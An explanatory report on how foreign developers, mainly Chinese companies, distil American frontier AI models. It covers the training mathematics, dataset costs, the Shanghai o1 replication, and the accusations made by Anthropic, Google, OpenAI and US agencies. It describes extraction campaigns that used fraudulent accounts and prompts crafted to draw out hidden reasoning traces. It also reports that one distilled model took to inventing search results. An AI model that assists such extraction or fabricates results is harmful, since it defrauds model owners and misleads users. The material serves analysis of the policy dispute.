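# Copying American frontier AI models: distillation, national AI infrastructure and bargaining power

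## What it means to copy a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. American companies build the strongest ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies and governments elsewhere can try to reach similar ability for less by copying. They can train their own model on an American model's answers, a technique called distillation. They can also obtain the model itself, or rebuild it from ideas that its makers have published or accidentally revealed.

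Chinese companies have drawn most of the attention so far, but in principle any country with the necessary staff and computers could copy a frontier model. If American firms lead, will other countries copy their models and build their own AI systems? If so, would that change who has power and who benefits?

### How companies make a model and sell its answers

Most leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that determines how strongly the connection counts. The network takes in text as numbers, passes them through the layers, and outputs a prediction. Training sets the weights automatically. Once training ends, the weights together are the model, and anyone who has them can run it.

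Training has two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the public internet. These pieces are called tokens, and they are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens come to about 75 words. At each step the model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, described training collections of several trillion words in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). At OpenAI's ratio, three trillion words would be about four trillion tokens. According to Bengio and colleagues,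 pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. It may well follow a question with more questions, because many web pages do the same. Post-training makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate chosen example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, which works especially well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the result. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the two methods reinforce each other because a model that has learned from good solutions can solve more practice problems, so it earns rewards on harder ones and learns better strategies.

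Post-training uses less computing power than pre-training and more human labour. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of the progress since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, and a smaller share to size alone. The growing importance of post-training makes copying easier, because post-training relies on good example answers, which somebody else's model can write.

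Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network, so inference occupies chips for as long as people use the model. Many recent models also write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The trace improves results on hard problems but requires more computation. A country that wants AI in its hospitals and ministries therefore needs chips long after training ends.

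Frontier companies mostly sell inference and keep the weights on their own machines. Ordinary users reach the model through an app or a website. Other companies' software reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that sends questions to the model and returns its answers. An API customer can use the model, and sometimes adjust it, but gets no copy of it and loses access if the provider closes the account.

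The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who release weights hold back the training data and code. Release is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, even if a website removes the file.

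### Weights, answers and methods

The word "copying" covers acts that leave the copier with very different things, and much of the public argument runs them together.

Obtaining a model's weights gives a copier more than any other method. Toner estimates that the weights of today's leading models take up several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. A thief would have the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the cost of training, and could then modify the model at will. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind. Obtaining weights lawfully is far more common, because some companies publish them. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI do so, as do some American firms, including OpenAI since August 2025, but the strongest American models remain closed.

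A follower with only API access can still use distillation, which means sending the American model a great many questions and training its own model on the replies. The new model has its own weights and may differ in size and design. Toner is firm that nobody can steal a model wholesale this way. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training, chiefly by supplying training data, and CNAS notes that the developer can target particular skills through its choice of questions. The technique is also ordinary. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which breaks the terms or access rules of the company that owns the original model. American officials call this "adversarial distillation".

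Methods are the easiest thing to take. They include the design of the network, the order of the training steps, research ideas and practical know-how. Researchers publish some of this openly. Toner told the senators that an algorithmic secret often amounts to a few sentences, and that it frequently moves to another company or country when a researcher changes jobs. But anyone who has only the methods must still assemble the data and pay for the whole training run.

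These routes can be combined. A Chinese company might study American papers, train partly on the answers of American models and then publish its own model's weights. A third country could download that model without dealing with an American company, so the copy that matters to most governments may come from a developer that itself copied American models.

### How the dispute arose

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score among publicly available models on 3 December 2026 in the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the American frontier. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models were tied for first place on another index, with Google close behind. China's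 progress in catching up became an issue in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, but describes two Chinese models of mid-2026, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, as capable of much of the programming work behind Anthropic's commercial success. OpenAI and Anthropic complained early in 2026 of mass distillation by Chinese firms, and the White House made the same accusation in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). On 8 September the National Security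 Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). China's foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

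### Owning a model and owning the chips

National AI infrastructure means the chips, data centres, power, models and staff that a country uses to train or run AI under its own control. Control is the most important condition in this definition, because a country can easily have one of these resources and lack another.

Once a government has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, no one can take the file back. But if it runs the model on machines rented from a foreign cloud company, that company can still cut it off. A government that uses its own data centre only to run an American model under licence depends on the seller for each new version. CNAS observes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer their cloud customers Chinese open-weight models, so a firm in a third country can use a Chinese model in an American data centre and own neither.

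Chips are also much harder to copy than models. Toner notes that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, operates the vast majority of those.

China is the clearest case of the split. CNAS judges that China has the talent, energy and data to rival the United States, but a large and growing deficit in computing power, because American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Chinese developers have responded by smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely and turning to domestic chips. Unauthorised distillation also eases the shortage, because the American model generates training data on American machines, which frees the Chinese developer's own chips for other work.

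### The conditions for a shift in power or benefits

For copying to change who has power or who benefits, several things have to go right in turn.

1. Access: a follower can obtain the weights, the answers or the methods of a leading model.
2. Transfer: what it obtains gives its own system real ability.
3. Time: the copy arrives while that ability is still worth having.
4. Chips and power: the country can run the copy at the scale its people and firms need.
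5. Leverage and benefits: having the copy improves the country's position in negotiations, or what its people get out of AI.

How hard each condition is to meet depends on what the follower has copied. A follower that downloads published weights has the model itself, which meets the conditions of access and transfer and leaves time and chips as the obstacles. A follower that distills a model needs access to an API whose owner may try to block it, and how much distillation transfers is disputed. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be even the main reason they keep up, and says the public evidence does not show how large its role is. If she is right, cutting off access would slow the followers but not stop them.

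Distillation needs a teacher model that already exists, so, as Bengio and colleagues write, it cannot directly advance the state of the art. But a company that distils and also does good research of its own might well build a better model than its teacher. Chan reports that Bessent said in September, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." His argument applies only to developers that do nothing except distil.

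A follower also may not need to get ahead. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers the small difference in knowledge between Kimi K3 and the best American model "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". The 98% looks like a figure of speech rather than a measurement, and the claim leaves out the remaining customers. How much lag a country can tolerate depends on what it wants the model for. An accounting firm can use a slightly older model, but that may not be good enough for an army trying to find flaws in an enemy's software before the enemy repairs them.

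The list puts leverage and benefits together, but a country can get the benefits without the leverage. Leverage depends on a country's outside option, meaning what it gets if it makes no deal. A government that can obtain AI only from American companies must accept their terms or go without. One with a working copy a few months behind the frontier can refuse and lose only the difference in capability, unless the copy runs on American chips and refusing puts the chip supply at risk. Bengio and colleagues write that open weights allow people with modest resources to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and to keep sensitive data on their own machines. A rural clinic benefits from this even if its government gains no bargaining power with the United States.

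## How one model is trained on another's answers

Distillation began as a way for a company to make its own models cheaper to run. Training several networks on the same data and averaging their predictions was already a familiar method, and the average is usually more accurate than a single network's predictions. But running all of them for every request is too expensive for a product with many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean therefore trained one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the larger system, the teacher. Rich Caruana and colleagues had pioneered a version of this earlier, and the 2015 paper generalized it and named it "distillation".

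### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a neural network settles on an answer, it gives every possible answer a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a language model the possible answers are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for every token it writes. Hinton and colleagues used a softmax with an adjustable number T, the temperature:

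pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of answer i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the answers. In normal use T is 1. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together, so the small ones become large enough to influence training.

Suppose a teacher model must continue the sentence "The ferry crossed the" with one of only three words. Two student models, A and B, are partway through training.

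| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student A, T = 1 | Student B, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 80% | 80% |
| lake | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 18% | 2% |
| desk | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2% | 18% |

Students A and B both give the teacher's next word, "river", a probability of 80%, so training on that word alone gives them the same loss of −ln 0.80, or 0.22. But student B rates "desk" nine times as likely as "lake", which the teacher's probabilities show to be a mistake. To use those probabilities, the training software computes the cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's. At T = 1, the cross-entropy is 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B. Training adjusts a student's weights to reduce it.

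When the correct answer is known, Hinton and colleagues combine the two kinds of training in one loss:

L = (1 − w) · T² · H(p, q) − w · ln r

In the first term, the teacher and student both use the raised temperature. In the second, r is the probability the student assigns to the correct answer at T = 1. The weight w sets how much the correct answer counts, and the researchers generally got the best results when it counted for considerably less than the teacher's probabilities. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² compensates for this. In the ferry example, raising T from 1 to 3 widens the gap between the two students in the first term from 0.10 to 1.02, so confusing lakes with desks counts about ten times as much.

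Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting that biased it against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

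### What an API customer gets

Google owned both the teacher and the student, so its researchers could read every probability. An API customer normally receives only the words the model chose, such as "river" in the example. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this makes the technical form of distillation impossible through an API.

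A persistent customer could ask the same question a thousand times and count the replies. The teacher above would answer "river" about 950 times, "lake" 47 times and "desk" twice. But a long answer has thousands of positions, and two replies stop being comparable at the first word where they differ. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of only ten tokens. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, a teaching text on post-training, explains how Kim and Rush got round this in 2016. They replaced the sum over all possible answers with one likely answer that the teacher had actually written. The loss then becomes

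L = −Σⱼ ln q(uⱼ | s, u₁ … uⱼ₋₁)

where s is the question, uⱼ is the teacher's j-th token, and q is the probability the student gives that token after reading the question and the earlier tokens. This is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, with a machine in place of the human who used to write the example answers. When people accuse a Chinese company of distilling Claude or GPT, they usually mean this.

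The student loses the information in the probabilities, but it can make up for some of that by training on more answers. It picks up the teacher's habits along with its skills. Lambert says this is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, since a phrase that recurs in the training text will recur in the student's answers.

### Four uses of a teacher

CNAS distinguishes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train its own. They differ in what the developer sends to the stronger model and which stage of training benefits.

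| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Stage it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating tasks and answers | A topic, sample problems or a list of questions | New problems, solutions and scenarios | Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning |
| Supplying reasoning traces | Hard problems, with a request for the full working | Step-by-step solutions | Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning |
| Cleaning data | A draft training set | Ratings, corrections and items to discard | Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning |
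| Grading | A task and the student's attempt at it | A score | Reinforcement learning |

Many developers also add a stage between pre-training and post-training. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* calls this stage mid-training and says it gives a model domain knowledge, such as code or medical databases. Lambert thinks distillation matters most in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, mainly because a few good examples can get a model to start reasoning in a useful way.

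Language models can now write good training questions as well as good answers. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on what makes a good set of reasoning examples. Student models trained on the best mathematics questions written by a language model had almost the same average score as those trained on the best written by people (58.8 and 58.5). According to Lambert, models before GPT-4 made too many mistakes to write or check training data reliably.

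Reasoning traces are harder to get. They show the student how to reach an answer, including the false starts and corrections, so most American developers now hide them from customers. CNAS notes that carefully worded prompts can still get a model to output its reasoning. In a 2026 post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks that Chinese developers do get reasoning out of the APIs this way, since answers without it would be very hard to train on. The alternative is to use an open-weight teacher, because anyone who runs one can see its full reasoning.

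Data cleaning attracts less attention than the other uses, although Lambert describes most distillation as work of this kind. Guha and colleagues had OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of programming questions and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they had a similar model answer each question and kept the questions that got the longest answers. In programming and mathematics, choosing questions this way raised average scores by 4 to 6% over choosing them at random. Trying to filter out wrong answers brought no significant improvement.

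People disagree most about using one model to grade another's answers. CNAS points out that judging whether a large program still works after conversion to another programming language takes a capable model, unlike checking that 1 + 2 = 3. A Chinese developer could therefore use a strong American model as the grader in reinforcement learning, for tasks that the developer cannot check itself. Lambert doubts that this happens on any significant scale, because grading by models is "messy" and nobody could afford to use the strongest ones for it. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, but Lambert thinks the small number of requests suggests that DeepSeek was only experimenting.

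The argument about cost depends heavily on how long the attempts are. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens the model reads. At that price, reading a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $80,000, which a large company could easily pay. Reading a million attempts of 10 million tokens each would cost $80 million. So Lambert is probably right about long programming projects, where a capable grader would help most, but less obviously right about short problems.

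### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student model trained on finished answers learns to predict the next token of text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, and may reach situations that never came up in training. One odd token makes the next error more likely. Lambert cites a result from research on imitation learning that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer twice as long accumulates four times the error. If the learner practises on its own attempts while an expert corrects each step, the error grows only in proportion to the length. Lambert calls this an analogy for language models because the proof assumes that each step is either right or wrong.

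On-policy distillation applies the remedy. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced a form close to the one developers use today.

1. The student receives a question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes, at each position, how probable it finds the token that the student chose.
3. The training software subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. The difference is the token's score.
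4. The software adjusts the student's weights to make tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

In the ferry example, student B gives "desk" a probability of 18%, while the teacher gives it 0.2%, so the token scores −4.3 if the student writes it. If the student writes "lake", the score is +0.9, because the teacher gives that word a higher probability than the student does. Ordinary reinforcement learning may give a single score to an answer of several thousand tokens, whereas here every token gets its own. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), scoring only the token that the student picked is the lightest and most common version. Other versions compare several candidates at each position. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), for example, uses the student's sixteen most likely tokens and extends the method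 to mid-training.

The second step is much easier with an open-weight teacher, because the teacher must assign probabilities to words the student wrote. A developer who holds the teacher's weights can run the student's answer through the network and read off the probabilities, which is impossible through an API that returns only text. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens, a condition that *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes in its definition of the technique. An American company's closed model and a Chinese company's student would normally meet neither condition. Lambert partly attributes the success of on-policy distillation among models from the same developer to their shared vocabulary.

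Developers have quickly adopted on-policy distillation. At DeepSeek and Xiaomi, separate teams train specialist models in fields such as mathematics or programming, and the companies then distil these into a single student. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a public training package that can use a teacher's scores alone or together with ordinary rewards. In a first trial on one machine with eight Nvidia chips, a Qwen model learned its teacher's shorter style of reasoning without losing performance, even though it received no reward for correct answers.

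The teacher need not be a stronger model. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A judge checked the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. Cursor then trained the model to write without the hints what it had written with them. The hints are ordinary text, so a closed American model could in principle supply them through an API. That would recover some of the benefit of on-policy training without access to that model's probabilities.

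### The Shanghai experiments

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published an early account of distilling an American reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had announced o1 two months earlier, and several groups already claimed to have reproduced it. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) argued that many of these projects were quietly training on o1's answers. The researchers did the same openly to show how easy it was, but withheld some details, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

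Their paper describes two experiments, and its better-known training set and better-known result come from different ones. For the first experiment, the researchers collected olympiad-level mathematics problems and discarded those that needed a picture or a proof, because they wanted numerical answers that a program could check. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the existing solutions to be longer and more detailed. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on these solutions to teach it the format, and afterward on tens of thousands of examples distilled from OpenAI's model.

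The teacher was o1-mini, which showed only a summary of its reasoning. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) explains that the researchers asked it to expand the summary. The student therefore learned from o1-mini's reconstruction of its reasoning, which may not match the original.

On the thirty problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the student solved 13, o1-preview 12, and o1-mini, the student's teacher, 21. The paper's title advertises the one-problem win over o1-preview. On an easier set of 500 problems, the student scored 87.2%, o1-preview 85.5% and o1-mini 90.0%. The comparison omits the score of Qwen2.5-Math-72B before training, so readers cannot tell how much of the result came from distillation and how much the Chinese model could already do.

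In their second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether training on mathematics would affect anything else. They selected about 5,000 of the distilled answers in which the model reflected on its own work and translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o-mini, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They then fine-tuned a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on these examples.

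Three experts then marked answers to 100 questions that mostly required planning. The average score rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. The model also became a little better at resisting false assumptions in a question. Its factual knowledge did not improve, and its accuracy on one Chinese test fell from 69.1% to 62.7%, partly because it had begun to act as if it were using a search engine, which it did not have, and to make up the results. Its overall safety score fell from 94.3% to 93.0%. From about 10,000 examples, the student seems to have picked up its teacher's way of working more easily than its reliability.

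Chinese companies have since used American models in more specialised ways. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes an Alibaba project from April 2025 in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several AI agents on a programming problem. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query, which a team can train on as often as it likes.

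### The size and price of a training set

The Shanghai sets were small by later standards. Lambert lists three public collections that show how quickly such sets have grown. The last column shows what it would cost to generate each collection's tokens with Claude Fable 5.2 at its standard price of $40 per million.

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example | Cost at $40 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
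| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | about 10 million | 190 | $400 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million | about 500 million | 500 | $20,000 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | about 10 billion | 8,300 | $400,000 |

Most of the growth since Tülu 3 comes from longer answers, because reasoning traces contain far more text than short replies. The number of different questions may even have fallen. Guha and colleagues collected sixteen answers to each question in OpenThoughts 3, so its 1.2 million examples cover about 75,000 questions. OpenThoughts 3 is similar in size to the dataset used for DeepSeek's R1, which CNAS, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts at 6.4 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks ten times that many would be reasonable, which would cost $8 million at Fable's price.

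Even at 500 tokens each, sending 1.2 million questions would add less than $5,000 to the cost. The choice of model affects the cost far more. At OpenAI's list prices for the GPT-6 family, which preceded GPT-6.2, ten billion tokens would cost $500,000 from the largest model, Astra, $100,000 from Sol and $5,000 from Luna. Customers who can wait may also pay less. Anthropic's rate card for the previous generation of Claude models lists a 50% discount for work submitted in batches. All these sums are small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop.

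The true cost is higher for two reasons. The calculation assumes that the customer receives ten billion tokens of useful reasoning, but closed APIs withhold that reasoning. Someone also has to find out which questions and answers work as training data. Guha and colleagues used 31,600 examples in each of their experiments. If 1,000 experiments had each needed new answers of the usual length, they would have used about 260 billion tokens, which would cost $10 million at Fable's price. In practice, the researchers could reuse many answers and relied on open-weight teachers. They also published their recipe, so the next developer can skip most of the search.

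They found that students taught by Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored about two points higher on average than those taught by DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself beat QwQ by 8 to 23 points on several tests. Both teachers are Chinese and open-weight. Lambert reports more widely that developers of open reasoning datasets have struggled to get good results from the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller one. If that holds for the large Chinese developers too, blocking their access to the newest American model would set them back less than one would expect from its test scores.

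### What the student still needs

All these student models were capable before distillation began. Guha and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the Shanghai team started from models ten times larger. Alibaba had already paid to pre-train all of these models. A country without its own base model would have to train or download one.

The student's developer also needs tasks. Lambert thinks finding good questions is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set, especially when a task needs an environment, such as a working copy of a program that the model can edit and test. A teacher can help write these, but the developer has to know which skills to ask for and check that the environments work. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own. His example is a physics test on which American models are far ahead.

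After supervised fine-tuning, developers produce more examples, filter them and run reinforcement learning at scale, in what Lambert calls "a long, strenuous process". Reinforcement learning now contributes much more to a model's final performance than it used to, so Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important in post-training. Developers can also borrow less from another company's model during reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. A developer short of chips can have an American company's machines write its example answers, but it must run these attempts on hardware it owns or rents.

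## What American firms and agencies say was taken

Most of the public evidence of unauthorised distillation comes from American AI companies, which can see their customers' accounts and requests. US agencies have since made their own accusations, and reporters have found published papers in which Chinese researchers describe the practice.

The dispute began soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained the model partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. In 2025 the House Select Committee on China found it "highly likely that DeepSeek used unlawful model distillation techniques". Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, quoted the finding in testimony to the committee.

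### The disclosures of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the same committee a memo alleging that DeepSeek was still training on answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI based the allegation on an internal review of accounts it associated with DeepSeek employees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed that someone had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for customers. Google inferred from the range of questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning traces.

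Google named no company or country behind this campaign. It attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and it had seen no direct attacks on its frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Toner told senators in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation by Chinese firms, but the February report does not support that claim about Google.

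Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the three companies had concealed who was behind the accounts.

MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges, nearly 80% of the total. It wanted Claude's skill at programming and at agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps and uses other software to do it. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

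Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million exchanges. It sought skills in agentic work, programming, data analysis and image interpretation, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Some of its requests asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

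Anthropic still put DeepSeek first in its announcement. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, attributes this to DeepSeek's fame in the United States. He expected so few examples to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and thought a small team had probably collected them without most of the company's model developers knowing.

### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert made a rough conversion of Anthropic's exchange counts into tokens, the usual measure of a training set. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. He left out DeepSeek, which would add less than 4 billion. The total would be 15 to 40 times the size of OpenThoughts 3, the largest of the three public collections in the previous section's table. At the current output price of Claude Fable 5.2, that many tokens would cost $6 million to $16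 million.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed length of an exchange, because Anthropic did not define an exchange or publish the average length of one. Lambert's range is reasonable for long programming tasks, which both companies wanted. But at 500 tokens each, the average in the Tülu 3 collection, the same exchanges would total about 8 billion tokens, fewer than OpenThoughts 3 contains.

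Repetition could also inflate the total. Agentic software often resends the whole conversation with every request. If Anthropic counted each request separately, and if the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens include what the customer sent, much of the text would be repeats of the same few conversations. The developers would also have discarded some answers before training. The estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the text used to train the student models than to a measurement of it, and Lambert himself calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact".

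### Alibaba and the September advisory

The White House made its April accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios, he argued that distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

Anthropic made its largest claim in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate Banking Committee. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest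 distillation campaign yet against Claude* identifies software engineering and agentic reasoning as the targets. If the exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes, Alibaba would have obtained roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens in 45 days, though the same doubts apply to this estimate.

Over the summer Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced commercial model. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated that charge in their advisory of 8 September. They added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had already named, and alleged that the six had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. That figure is too vague to test Lambert's estimate, since "billions" could mean five billion or five hundred billion.

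The agencies were more precise about which models the companies had used. The table compares Anthropic's counts with the agencies' main allegations, as listed in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | Claude exchanges alleged by Anthropic | American models named by the agencies | Student models and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
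| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Claude 3.7 and several Claude 4 models, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Grok 4 | R1 and V3; legal work, reasoning, agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Kimi K2 and K3; software engineering, mathematics |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet and Opus, Gemini | M2 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen; customer service, agentic tasks |
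| StepFun | – | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 variants | Step 4; programming, agentic tasks |
| Z.AI | – | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Some of the models in the DeepSeek row came out too late to help train the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all came out after that, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions released under the same names. Of the models in that row, only the GPT-4 variants could have helped train the R1 that caused alarm in January 2025.

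The agencies also called DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million it reported for training V3, "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of the data acquired by distillation. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no independent accounting. Buying the answers would probably add little to the figure, since ten billion tokens cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars at the prices in the previous section. The agencies' objection is stronger if "true cost" includes what American companies spent developing the teacher models.

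The agencies' only claim about the Chinese state's role was that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, their position is that Beijing tacitly encouraged the companies but gave no orders.

### How Anthropic traced the accounts

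Accusing a developer of distillation involves several inferences. The provider has to work out who controls an account, decide whether the requests were meant for training, and show that the developer trained a particular model on the answers.

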